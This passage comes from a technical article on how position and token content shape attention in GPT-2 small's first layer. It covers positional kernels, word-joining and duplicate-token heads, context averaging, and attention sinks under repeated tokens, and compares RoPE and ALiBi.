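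*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the model's sinks to an interaction between the query bias, the key weights and the first layer's MLP, which transforms the position vector. This explanation differs from the LayerNorm rule but does not conflict with it, because the first layer's MLP runs after that layer's attention and so can affect attention only from the second layer on.

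The last position vector probably had too little training. GPT-2 never had to predict a 1,025th token during training, so Kamoda and colleagues suspect that the query at position 1,024 went untrained. No later token could attend to that position either. In the head they plot, the numerator of $T^{pp}$ stays flat around zero when the current token is at position 1,024, whereas the curves for the four preceding positions are nearly identical.

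### Positional kernels

The expansion describes scores. To see what position does to the weights, it helps to regroup the terms by the attended position. Gibson's *Positional kernels of attention heads* divides each key into a part $k^P_j$ that depends only on the position and a part $k^E_j$ that depends only on the token. The score is then a sum, and its exponential is a product:

$$e^{s_{ij}} = e^{q_i \cdot k^P_j / \sqrt{d_k}} \cdot e^{q_i \cdot k^E_j / \sqrt{d_k}}$$

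Call the second factor $g_{ij}$, the content factor. The positional kernel is the softmax of the position part alone:

$$\kappa_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k^P_j / \sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k^P_m / \sqrt{d_k}}}$$

Put both into the formula for the attention weight, and the denominator of the kernel cancels, leaving

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\kappa_{ij} \, g_{ij}}{\sum_{m \le i} \kappa_{im} \, g_{im}}$$

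If all the tokens are identical, all the content factors are equal and cancel too, so the attention pattern is the kernel itself.

In the "iens" example, the content factors are 20 for "_sap", 1 for "the" and 2 for "iens". If the kernel at the third position is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the first, second and third tokens, multiplying the content factors by the kernel gives 0.1, 6 and 1.2 in "the _sap iens", so "_sap" gets a weight of 0.82. In "_sap the iens", the products are 2, 0.3 and 1.2, and "_sap" gets 0.57. Without the kernel, "_sap" gets 0.87 in either order. Two copies of a word have equal content factors, so the ratio of their weights is the ratio of the kernel values at their positions.

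In terms of the earlier expansion, the kernel contains $T^p$, $T^{pp}$ and $T^{ep}$, and the content factor contains $T^e$, $T^{ee}$ and $T^{pe}$. The kernel can change with the current token only through $T^{ep}$, one of the terms that barely mattered in the removal test. This agrees with Gibson's observation that the kernels depend only weakly on the current token.

#### How good the approximation is

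The factorisation is not exact because of LayerNorm's divisor. Separating position from token requires a divisor for the position part that does not depend on the token, and one for the token part that does not depend on the position. The approximation with $C^2$ supplies these. Gibson substituted approximate keys that separate content from position and compared the resulting attention patterns with the true ones. They typically differed by a total variation distance of about 0.05, meaning that shifting about 5% of the attention would turn one pattern into the other. The approximation should be least accurate near the start of a text, where the lengths of the position vectors vary most.

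#### Three shapes

The kernels in GPT-2 small's first layer come in three shapes. Some fall off sharply within a few tokens, some decay slowly over a longer stretch, and some are close to uniform over the whole text. Kamoda and colleagues describe a preference for nearby tokens as a general feature of the first layer, but in the heads with near-uniform kernels, position contributes very little to that preference. The next section covers which heads have each shape and what they do with it.

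The kernels are often translation equivariant, meaning that if the current token moves ten places along, the kernel moves with it and keeps its shape. Many of GPT-2's first-layer heads have learned to weight positions mostly by their distance from the current token, though the model's design doesn't require this. Its position vectors mark absolute positions, so a head could in principle favour position 37 wherever the current token is.

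A kernel's width can be expressed as a number of tokens,

$$N_i = \frac{1}{\sum_{j \le i} \kappa_{ij}^2}$$

which equals $m$ if the kernel is spread evenly over $m$ tokens. Width determines how much the surrounding words disturb a weight. The denominator of $a_{ij}$ is an average of content factors, weighted by the kernel. If the tokens were independent draws from some distribution, and the current token stayed fixed, the variance of that average would be

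$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{j \le i} \kappa_{ij} \, g_{ij}\Big) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{N_i}$$

With a width of 4 tokens, the denominator fluctuates half as much as a single content factor, and with a width of 100, a tenth as much. Replacing one neighbour in a local head can therefore change every other weight considerably. In a wide head with fairly even content factors, the denominator is nearly constant, so the weight on a token is roughly proportional to its kernel value times its content factor.

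Tokens in real text are not drawn independently, so Gibson also computed the denominators on web pages and well-known books. The denominators were fairly stable in the wide heads. In the two least stable of these heads, they followed the local density of keywords but still varied much less than in the heads with local kernels.

### Where position multiplies instead of adding

For ALiBi the factorisation is exact, because the penalty $-m(i-j)$ does not depend on the tokens and never passes through LayerNorm. The kernel is multiplied by $e^{-m}$ with each step back. In a long text, it is about 4 tokens wide at the steepest slope, 1/2, and about 512 tokens wide at the shallowest, 1/256.

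RoPE allows no such split. For a key that stands $\Delta$ places before the query, the formula in *Momentum Attention* (2026) gives the contribution of a pair of entries with frequency $\theta$ to the dot product as

$$(q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2) \cos(\theta \Delta) + (q_1 k_2 - q_2 k_1) \sin(\theta \Delta)$$

The tokens determine the expressions in brackets, and distance determines the cosine and sine that multiply them. Under RoPE, doubling the length of a key vector doubles how much the score changes when the key moves one place back. If the score were the sum of a token part and a distance part, that change would be the same for every key.

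RoPE has no kernel independent of the tokens. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that for any query and any distance, some key gets its largest weight at exactly that distance. Scores tend to fall with distance when every entry of the queries and keys is 1, but the paper finds no such decay for random vectors. *LLM Biases* (2026) adds that two identical tokens at different distances can get different scores, and that distance alone does not determine which score is higher. In RoPE models, a preference for nearby tokens has to come from the learned queries and keys. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this preference may be obvious in both ALiBi and RoPE models because their designers fix the position parameters before training, but that reasoning holds only for ALiBi.

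One can still write a RoPE score as a sum if the second term is allowed to involve the tokens. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, takes the score at distance zero and adds a remainder:

$$n_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta} W_K \, n_j = n_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, n_j + n_i^\top W_Q^\top (R_{-\Delta} - I) W_K \, n_j$$

The first term on the right is an ordinary token affinity. The remainder contains all the effects of distance, but it also depends on both tokens. Bento compares the sizes of the two matrices using a number $\rho$ for each head, computed from the weights alone. He divides the sum of the squared entries of the remainder's matrix by the same sum for $W_Q^\top W_K$, then averages over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's score for any given pair of tokens is the same at all the sampled distances.

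A large $\rho$ is less informative, because it measures how much distance could affect the scores, not how much it does. The measure treats all input directions equally, but the first layer receives only the vectors in the vocabulary, which may have only small components in the directions where the remainder is large. Bento's evidence also comes from a different kind of head, the induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. A first-layer head can't do this by itself, because its keys contain no information about neighbouring tokens. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the strongest induction heads all had a comparatively low $\rho$, though a low $\rho$ doesn't by itself make a head an induction head.

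### When a RoPE head still has a kernel

Every token has a kernel, which is the attention pattern a head produces when the text consists only of copies of that token. In GPT-2, the kernel is roughly the same for every token. In a RoPE model, it can differ for each pair of query and key, so a single kernel for the whole head makes sense only if the kernel changes little from one key to the next.

That happens if a head's queries all point in much the same direction, and its keys do too. *TriAttention* (2026), which proposes a way of saving memory when models write long answers, reports that this is common. Write each vector before rotation as a fixed centre plus a deviation, $q = \bar q + \delta q$ and $k = \bar k + \delta k$. The score then has four parts, and the one with both centres depends on distance alone:

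$$\bar q \cdot R_{-\Delta} \bar k = \sum_f |\bar q_f| \, |\bar k_f| \cos(\omega_f \Delta + \phi_f)$$

The sum runs over the pairs of entries, $\omega_f$ is the frequency of pair $f$, and $\phi_f$ is the angle between the two centres in that pair. Dividing this curve by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and applying the softmax gives a kernel for the head. The query centre has much the same role as the constant $\tilde b_Q$ in GPT-2. In the first layer, it is the average query over the vocabulary, weighted by how often each token occurs, so the embeddings and the token frequencies determine the curve.

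The paper measures concentration by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, which gives 1 if they all point the same way. In Qwen3-8B, about 90% of the heads had a ratio above 0.95, on mathematics, code and chat alike. The researchers tested the curves on a sequence of about 10,000 tokens by correlating the predicted scores with the real ones at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The mean correlation was 0.72 for the first head of the first layer. Across all heads in three models, from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the average was above 0.5.

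A correlation of 0.72 means that distance accounts for roughly half the variation in that head's scores at the sampled distances. Individual tokens can still affect the scores substantially, even though the vectors are tightly clustered. If all the queries have the same length, a concentration of 0.95 lets a typical query differ from the centre by about 31% of that length.

A head can also have a kernel because rotation barely changes its scores. *AdaRoPE* (2026) notes that setting all of RoPE's frequencies to zero is the same as having no position encoding, and that setting only some of them to zero gives partial RoPE. The pairs that do not rotate contribute an amount to the score that depends only on the tokens, not on the distance between them. If a head in an ordinary RoPE model relies mainly on its slowest pairs, its scores barely change over moderate distances, so its kernel is nearly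 uniform whichever tokens are involved.

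## What GPT-2's first-layer heads respond to

On real text, a first-layer head's attention weights depend on both its positional kernel and its content factors, which reflect its preference for some tokens over others. Researchers have read these preferences from the learned weights of all 12 first-layer heads in GPT-2 small. A few heads attend from the end of a word split into several tokens to its beginning, a few attend to earlier copies of the current token, and about half average over roughly the last 50 tokens.

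### Joining the pieces of words

Kamoda and colleagues collected words and names that GPT-2's tokenizer splits in two, such as "sapiens", which becomes "_sap" and "iens". They took the second piece as the current token and computed its token affinity with all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For "iens", heads 4 and 7 both rank "_sap" first, and head 7 ranks "Al", as in "Aliens", second. The pattern also holds for names and phrases made of whole words. For "_Korea", head 7 ranks "_North" first and "_South" third, and for "_chloride" its top eight include "_aluminum", "_copper" and "_sodium".

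Kamoda and colleagues also tested the whole vocabulary, because striking examples are easy to find in a table with 2.5 billion entries. They used counts of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. For a given current token, they ranked all tokens by affinity, moved a threshold down the ranking, and calculated the share of the bigram counts that came from tokens above each threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is close to 1 if the tokens that usually come before the current one are at the top of the ranking, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. With "iens" as the current token, the AUROC is 0.90 for head 7 and 0.57 for head 1. Averaged over all current tokens, it ranges from 0.88 for head 7 to 0.29 for head 5.

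A high affinity with "_sap" helps to rebuild "sapiens" only if the head attends to the "_sap" right before "iens" rather than one 300 tokens earlier. Heads 3, 4 and 7 have the sharply local kernels, with most of their weight on about the last five tokens. These kernels keep their shape as the current token's position changes, so each head treats "sapiens" in much the same way wherever it occurs. Gibson classifies these three as the word-joining heads.

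Most tokens do not need to be joined to a neighbour to form a word. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) ran GPT-2 small on random tokens, whose neighbours rarely form words. Head 3 put an average weight of 0.97 on the current token, and head 4 put 0.83 there. Head 7 is not among the ten heads with the highest weights on the current token, so it must have put less than 0.17 there and attended mostly to tokens that did not need joining. Kamoda and colleagues point out that a model should join tokens selectively, since a word with a single token needs no joining. They do not explain how GPT-2 turns off the preference for nearby tokens in such cases.

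### Common and rare tokens

The bigram test uses only the token affinity $T^{ee}$, but attention also depends on the token bias $T^e$, which raises or lowers a token's score whatever the current token is. In head 7, the bias has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so it generally favours rare tokens. In head 1, the correlation is −0.31. Kamoda and colleagues treat rarity as a rough sign that a token is informative. By that measure, the bias in head 7 favours informative tokens such as "_sap" over "the".

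This preference must come from information about frequency in the direction of the embeddings, not their length. Rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings, but LayerNorm makes the lengths almost equal before they reach the head.

The AUROC is also harder to interpret because the test uses the token affinity but leaves out the token bias. Common tokens such as "the" and "of" come before many different words, so they account for a large share of the bigram counts. A head that gave every common token a high affinity would do well on the test without distinguishing one word pair from another. In head 7, the token bias more than reverses the average preference in the token affinity, so tokens with a high average affinity tend to end up with lower scores once both terms are included. Comparing the result with a ranking of tokens by frequency alone would show how much of the 0.88 comes from specific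 pairs.

Position has a smaller effect on the preference for rare tokens. In all of the twelve heads except 5 and 11, the mixed term $T^{pe}$ favours common tokens near the start of a text and rare ones near the end. The reason is unclear.

### Where the bigram test and the kernels disagree

The table sets the AUROC figures from Kamoda and colleagues beside Gibson's kernels and classes.

| Head | AUROC | Positional kernel | Gibson's class |
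|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | local | word-joining |
| 11 | 0.81 | near-uniform | unclear |
| 6 | 0.79 | slow decay | context-averaging |
| 0 | 0.73 | slow decay | context-averaging |
| 4 | 0.69 | local | word-joining |
| 3 | 0.63 | local | word-joining |
| 10 | 0.62 | slow decay | context-averaging, partly duplicate-token |
| 2 | 0.55 | slow decay | context-averaging |
| 8 | 0.44 | slow decay | context-averaging |
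| 1 | 0.40 | slow decay | duplicate-token |
| 9 | 0.40 | slow decay | context-averaging |
| 5 | 0.29 | near-uniform | duplicate-token |

Heads 11 and 6 score higher than heads 3 and 4, yet Gibson does not count them as word-joining. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. The AUROC ignores position, and head 11's kernel is nearly uniform. If "_sap" occurs both directly before "iens" and 300 tokens earlier, head 11 gives the two copies similar weights, so it may favour the right tokens but can't reliably pick out the adjacent copy.

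Head 6 is more debatable because its kernel decays over dozens of tokens, but many of its highest affinities join pieces of foreign or invented names and of programming code. In code, the two halves of a unit, such as a pair of brackets, can be far apart, so a slowly decaying kernel would help link them. A single label per head hides the fact that a head can favour bigram partners and still average over a wide context. Head 11's preferences are harder to interpret. Its scores vary by far the most when the current token is "_Edition", and many of the other tokens with large variation relate to games and fiction.

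To have an AUROC of 0.29, head 5 must rank many of the usual preceding tokens below most of the vocabulary. Few words directly follow themselves, so favouring copies of the current token also lowers the score, but only slightly, because the current token is just one of the 50,257 entries in the ranking.

### Attending to repeated tokens

In head 1, token affinities range from −47 to 127, and the highest are between identical tokens, so the diagonal of the score table stands out clearly. After division by $\sqrt{d_k} = 8$, a token with an affinity of 100 gets about 270,000 times the attention weight of a token with an affinity of 0, other things being equal. Head 7's affinities range only from −35 to 31, and its table has no visible diagonal.

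In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small uses such heads to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scored the right name, here "Mary", above the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. To find the heads responsible, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names and measured how much the gap between the two names' scores changed. The heads they call duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on the position of the earlier copy. Later heads use this information to shift attention away from "John", so the model predicts "Mary".

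A first-layer head in GPT-2 can detect the repetition of "John" because the query at the second "John" and the key at the first come from the same token embedding. This was not possible in Adhikari's toy model, where the query came from a fixed marker.

#### Near and far copies

A duplicate-token head always has somewhere to attend, because the current token matches itself perfectly. If there is an earlier copy, the kernel determines how the head splits its attention weight between that copy and the current token. Gibson describes head 1 as favouring nearby copies and head 5 as attending almost evenly to copies at any distance. Head 5 also partly treats some very common tokens, such as the comma, the full stop and "and", as copies of one another.

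The random-token test by Yamagiwa and colleagues lets us estimate how head 5 splits its weight between the current token and an earlier copy. Each of the 128 sequences had 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, so every token in the second half had a copy 100 places back. Head 5 gave this copy an average weight of 0.70. Its weight on the current token averaged 0.64 over the whole sequence. That weight can't exceed 1 in the first half, so it must average at least 0.28 in the second. It also can't average more than 0.30 there if 0.70 goes to the copy. The older copy therefore gets more than twice the weight of the current token, whereas a uniform kernel would weight them equally. This fits head 5's position terms, which favour the start of the text. However, the test covers only the first 200 positions, and the kernel may be flatter further on.

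For head 1, the average weights are 0.13 on the copy and 0.92 on the current token, so the current token gets about 0.85 in the second half. If the head's kernel decays exponentially, a ratio of 0.85 to 0.13 over 100 tokens means the weight falls by a factor of $e$ about every 54 tokens. In the example sentence, the first "John" is six places before the second and would get about 47% of head 1's attention.

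Distance also helps explain a disagreement about head 10. Wang and colleagues label heads 1 and 10 as duplicate-token heads, along with one in the fourth layer, while Yamagiwa and colleagues replace head 10 with head 5. Head 10 puts only about a quarter of its attention on identical tokens and favours nearby ones, so a copy 100 places back gets almost no attention, but the repeated names in sentences like the one about John and Mary are much closer together. From a pronoun, head 10 tends to attend more to words the pronoun might refer to than to another copy of the pronoun. Gibson suggests that heads 1 and 10 help with grammatical tasks within a sentence and that head 5 detects repetition across longer stretches.

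#### Duplicate-token heads in the whole model

Duplicate-token heads are rare outside the early layers. In the random-token test, only heads 5 and 1 in the first layer and one head in the fourth gave the earlier copy of the current token an average weight above 0.05. The fourth-layer head gave it 0.66. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, are mostly in the middle layers.

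This evidence comes from running the model, although the main topic of the paper is a comparison of weights. Each head's query, key, value and output matrices span 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional running vector. The projection kernel measures the overlap between two subspaces as

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_m$$

where $\theta_m$ are the principal angles, the angles between the best-matching directions in the two subspaces. The result is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Applied to one head's output matrix and a later head's value matrix, it indicates how much of the first head's output the later head could pass on. On a score derived from these overlaps, head 1 comes first among all 144 heads in the model. The score doesn't correct for layer position, however, and first-layer heads have the most later heads to match. The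 projection kernel also can't identify a duplicate-token head by itself, because it compares whole subspaces and not the scores of particular tokens.

### Neurons that respond to distant repeats

The first layer's MLP has 3,072 neurons, which receive the attention output and the original embedding. Gibson looked for neurons that respond to head 5 and found some sensitive to the distance between copies of a word.

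All copies of a word have the same token embedding, so the token part of head 5's output is nearly the same whichever copy it attends to. The position part does change, because GPT-2 adds position vectors before it computes the values. Let $f(j)$ be the contribution to a neuron's input from the position vector at $j$ if head 5 puts all its attention there. For neuron 1168, $f$ falls along a nearly straight line and crosses zero around position 500. Compared with a token that has no earlier copy, a repeated token at position $i$ adds

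$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, \big( f(j) - f(i) \big) \approx c \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, (i - j)$$

where $c$ is the steepness of the line. The sum on the right is the average distance to the copies, counting the current token as a copy at distance zero. At an average distance of 100 tokens, the neuron's input rises by about 1.

Head 5 alone would be a poor detector of repeated words because $f$ is higher at early positions. A word at position 100 with no earlier copy would raise the neuron's input more than a repeated word at position 500. The other heads largely correct this. Most of them attend to about the last 30 tokens, so the position part of their output depends mainly on the current position, and this part rises as head 5's falls. After the first 200 positions, the combined position effect for a token without an earlier copy settles at about −0.2.

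The neuron responds most to words that recur every paragraph or so. Very common words barely activate it, because their copies are too close together. Gibson suspects that later layers use such neurons to continue repeated passages, but did not trace what happens to their output.

Researchers often test a head's importance by replacing its output with an average over similar sentences, as Wang and colleagues did. This test can miss the correction by the other heads. If the average preserves the position of the current token, it also preserves those heads' contribution, so the neuron would seem to depend only on head 5 and perhaps head 1.

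### Averaging the context

Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 have similar kernels, which decay exponentially over about 50 tokens. Gibson combines them into one approximate formula. It starts from the exact attention weight, $\kappa_{ij} \, g_{ij}$ divided by a sum over all earlier tokens, and makes three simplifications. All six heads get the same kernel $\kappa$, the current token is always "the", and each head's denominator is a constant $Z_h$. The token part of the six heads' combined output is then

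$$\sum_{j \le i} \kappa_{ij} \, u(t_j), \qquad u(t) = \sum_h \frac{g_h(t)}{Z_h} \, W_O^h W_V^h \, n(t)$$

where $g_h(t)$ is the content factor of token $t$ in head $h$ and $n(t)$ is its normalised embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $u(t)$, and the heads add up these vectors with weights that fade with distance.

This is close to a bag of words, a text classification method that counts a document's words and ignores their order. Here order matters only through the kernel's slow decay. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same tokens but swap two nouns that are three tokens apart. If the kernel falls by a factor of $e$ over 50 tokens, the nouns' weights differ by about 6%, so the six heads provide almost no information about who bit whom.

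The approximation limits what the first layer can represent about the wider context. The layer can distinguish Spanish from English, or praise from complaint, only by which tokens occur. Related topics, such as topology and other areas of mathematics, should also have similar representations because their texts share many tokens.

#### When the denominator is nearly constant

Treating $Z_h$ as constant is a reasonable simplification because wide kernels keep the softmax denominator fairly stable. Among these six heads, the denominator varies most in head 6, which gives more weight to keywords, and head 8, which favours function words. Gibson expects errors on ordinary prose of at most about 25% for these two heads and much smaller errors for the others.

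The assumption is less accurate near the start of a text. Researchers usually place GPT-2's end-of-text token there, and it has a large content factor in these heads, so it gets much of their attention for the first 50 to 100 tokens. If it gets half the attention weight, the text's topic contributes half as much as it would without that token. The same mathematical passage can therefore produce a weaker signal at the start of a document than later on.

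#### Predicting neurons from token contributions

The formula also gives each token a fixed contribution to each MLP neuron, equal to the dot product of $u(t)$ with the neuron's input weights. Gibson selected the roughly 100 neurons, out of 3,072, for which at least one token contributed more than 5. For most of them, the tokens with the largest contributions pointed to a recognisable topic, language or tone, such as Spanish, astronomy, cooking or medieval history. One neuron gets about +1 from tokens with an opening bracket and −1 from tokens with a closing bracket, which gives it a rough, fading count of unclosed brackets.

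Gibson then compared the predictions with the model's behaviour. For neuron 1710, which responds to religious texts, the predicted input rose and fell with the real one, and the two mostly agreed on whether the neuron was active. At individual tokens, the prediction was off by about 0.5 in either direction. In later layers, heads that average over many positions could remove much of this error, but a computation that needs exact values could not rely on the approximation.

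Gibson considers the use of a fixed current token the main source of error. Heads 0, 2 and 8 favour different words depending on the current token, and these preferences vary by topic. Sport and programming are prominent in head 0, fiction and geography in head 2, and cars and drugs in head 8. A function word such as "the" has no topic, so fixing it as the current token hides this variation. For a more specific word, the heads still produce something like a bag of tokens, but they weight the tokens differently.

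#### British English or price lists

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking for what the passages that activate it most have in common. Neuron 704 shows how this can mislead. Its strongest activations in OpenWebText come mainly from price lists full of "£" signs, and an automated description of the neuron mentions large financial amounts.

The token contributions suggest that the neuron distinguishes British from American English, which helps the model choose between spellings. "British", "London", "favour", "behaviour", "defence" and "£" have high positive values, while "color", "favor", "defense", "Texas" and "attorney" are among the most negative.

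The bag-of-tokens formula explains why price lists activate the neuron most. The heads' contribution to the neuron is a weighted average over tokens, so it is highest when a text consists almost entirely of the tokens that contribute most. Suppose that "£" contributes 5 and a neutral word contributes 0. A list in which every other token is "£" averages about 2.5. A page of British prose in which one token in ten contributes as much as "£" averages only 0.5, though it is a far more typical example of what the neuron detects. The top passages also contain none of the American words, because those lower the neuron's input.

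### What the weights leave out

An accurate reading of the weights can still give a poor prediction if it omits a relevant factor. For example, the position-only prediction by Kamoda and colleagues worked for head 7 but not for head 1. Head 1's kernel has a decay length of about 54 tokens, so it assigns the current token only about 2% of the weight in a long text. But in the first half of the random-token sequences, where the current token had no earlier copies, it received at least 97% of head 1's attention on average.

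Adding the token preferences, which can all be computed from the weights, fixes this case. The softmax denominators that Gibson treats as constants can't be computed this way, because they depend on which tokens tend to occur together in real text. Gibson argues that models often rely on such regularities, which makes their algorithms hard to read from the weights alone. Training did not have to produce this regularity, since a wide kernel would also average out random content factors.

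Gibson estimated the denominators from a single text with an average share of keywords, which was enough to identify neurons without searching a large corpus for examples. The resulting constants apply only to similar text, and Gibson limits the error estimates to prose because code has a different mix of tokens. For small toy models, Gibson proposes grouping inputs by the size of their denominators and proving how often each group can occur, which would bound the error without checking every possible text.

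## Why repeated tokens give the same output whatever the pattern

In ordinary text, a head's output depends on its softmax denominators, which vary with the tokens that occur together. When a text repeats a single token, a first-layer head in many models has exactly the same output at every position, whatever its denominators, kernel or attention pattern.

### The proof

Take a text of identical tokens with nothing in front of them, not even a BOS token, and a model in which position affects only queries, keys or scores, as with RoPE and ALiBi. Every position starts from the same token embedding, so every position has the same normalised vector $n$ and the same value $v = W_V n$. The attention output is

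$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, v = W_O \Big( \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \Big) v = W_O v$$

The attention weights may differ between positions, but they always sum to 1, so they don't affect the output when every value vector is the same $v$. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is $W_O v$ whatever follows it. When the token is repeated, every later position has the same output.

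Kiya and colleagues call this state value-non-mixing, meaning that every token given weight by position $i$ has the same value as position $i$ itself. The output at position $i$ is therefore that value, even if the head spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens.

The argument extends to the whole model. Adding the attention output to the running vector, normalising, and applying the MLP all work on one position at a time, so equal inputs give equal results. The running vectors leaving the first layer are therefore equal, so the second layer also receives the same vector at every position, and this repeats up to the last layer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives this induction for models with RoPE, ALiBi, relative position biases or no position encoding. Such a model predicts the same next-token probabilities after one "the" as after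 a thousand, apart from small rounding differences.

Measurements in trained models agree with the proof. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, which uses RoPE, the word "sink" over and over. At the first fifteen positions, the lengths of the value vectors ranged from 0.4607 to 0.4627, compared with 0.46 to 4.75 in a text starting "Once upon a time". In BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, the lengths at the first eight positions agreed to within 0.0001. Equal lengths don't prove that the vectors are equal, but the queries, keys and running vectors were just as uniform.

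The result also helps explain a failure reported in *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025). The paper describes training autoencoders in which an encoder compresses a text of 512 tokens into a single vector and a decoder reconstructs the text from it. Transformers learned this poorly when every position of the decoder received a copy of the same vector. Badger and Neligeorge suspected that RoPE did not make the copies different enough. By the proof above, RoPE does not make the decoder's outputs different at all, so apart from rounding, the decoder must predict the same token probabilities at all 512 positions. Training improved greatly when each position received a different projection of the vector. Masked mixers, which replace attention with learned convolution weights, did better with the copies, probably because those weights need not sum to 1.

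### A pattern with no effect

The proof fixes the output but not the attention pattern. Gu and colleagues work out the pattern for repeated tokens under each position scheme. Without position encoding, all scores are equal, and each of the $i$ tokens in view gets a weight of $1/i$. With ALiBi, the pattern is the head's positional kernel:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{-m(i-j)}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{-m(i-l)}}$$

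At the tenth copy, a head with a slope of 1/2 puts 40% of its attention on the current token and 0.4% on the first one. A head with a slope of 1/256 puts about 10% on each of the ten. Swapping these two patterns would change neither head's output on this input, so the different plots don't show that one head tracks the last few words and the other the whole text.

RoPE patterns are less regular, because the score is a sum of waves whose sizes depend on the token. Gu and colleagues show only that no single copy can hold much of the weight forever. If $\xi$ is the length of the query times the length of the key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, then at position $t$

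$$a_{tj} \le \frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1}$$

For $\xi = 1$, no copy can get more than about 10% of the attention at position 64. For $\xi = 5$, the limit at that position is 99.7%, and it drops to 50% only at about 22,000 copies. The bound is therefore weak for short texts unless the scores are small.

Their proposition on T5, a model that adds a bias to each score according to distance, is harder to accept. T5 sorts distances into numbered buckets and learns a bias for each bucket, but the formula uses the bucket number as the bias. The scores would then rise with distance, and the first of ten copies would get 63% of the tenth copy's attention, although the proposition says that no sink forms. T5's actual pattern depends on the biases it learns in training, but the output is the same at every position either way.

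Experiments on trained models are more informative than the bounds. Gu and colleagues counted the heads across all layers in which the first token gets an average attention weight above 0.3.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

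The three models with zeros use RoPE. They keep most of their sinks when given random tokens, so the sinks do not require meaningful text, but they do require the first token to differ from the others in some way. Uniform attention would give the first of 64 copies an average weight of only 0.07. Fu and colleagues' plots for "the the the" show the same change in Llama 2 and BLOOM, where fairly even attention that fades with distance replaces the sink.

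Most texts contain different tokens, but the proof has a useful approximate version for them. Let $a$ and $b$ be two attention patterns for the same position. Then

$$\Big\| \sum_j a_j v_j - \sum_j b_j v_j \Big\| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j |a_j - b_j| \cdot \max_{j,l} \| v_j - v_l \|$$

The first factor on the right is the total variation distance, or how much attention has to move to turn one pattern into the other. The second is the largest difference between the values at any two positions the head can attend to. Moving 90% of the attention has no effect on the output if the values are equal, and little effect if they are close. A plot of attention weights shows only the first factor.

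Training on a text of identical tokens also gives a model no information about where to attend. Changing $W_Q$ or $W_K$ cannot alter the output on such a text, so the gradient of the loss is zero for both matrices. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models without position encoding, where the attention pattern also stays uniform. It also shows that a RoPE head can attend more to some positions than others even when all tokens are identical, and that changing the head's weights can change this pattern. But the pattern does not affect the loss on that text, so the gradient for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ is zero under RoPE too.

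### When position changes the values

GPT-2 breaks the proof at its first step, because its position vectors give two copies of "the" different values. If LayerNorm's divisor is roughly constant, as it is for most positions in GPT-2 small, and $W_V$ absorbs LayerNorm's fixed scaling, the output for a repeated token with embedding $e$ is approximately

$$o_i \approx \frac{W_O W_V}{\sigma} \Big( e + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, p_j \Big) + \text{constant}$$

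The token part is still the same whatever the pattern, but the position part is a weighted average of position vectors, so it depends on the pattern. Gibson found neurons that respond to the distance between copies, and these neurons rely on the position part.

In the table of sinks, 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL still have a sink at the first of many identical tokens. Gu and colleagues tested whether the first position vector is responsible. When they replaced it with the vector for position 5, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 62.28% to 0.20%. With the vector for position 20, it fell to 10.63%. When they instead swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5, the fifth token had a sink in 57.63% of heads and the first in 1.44%. After a swap between positions 1 and 20, the twentieth token had a sink in 51.70% of heads and the first in 8.95%.

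In GPT-2 XL, the causal mask alone does not account for most of these sinks, because the first token can attend only to itself both before and after the swap. However, the counts combine all layers, so they don't show how much of the change occurs in the first layer. It is also unclear why vectors from later in the text preserve more of the original sink.

Some newer designs make values depend on position while keeping RoPE. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, rotate each value by the angle for its own position and then turn the head's output back by the angle for the current position:

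$$o_i = W_O R_i^{-1} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} R_j v_j = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} R_{j-i} v_j$$

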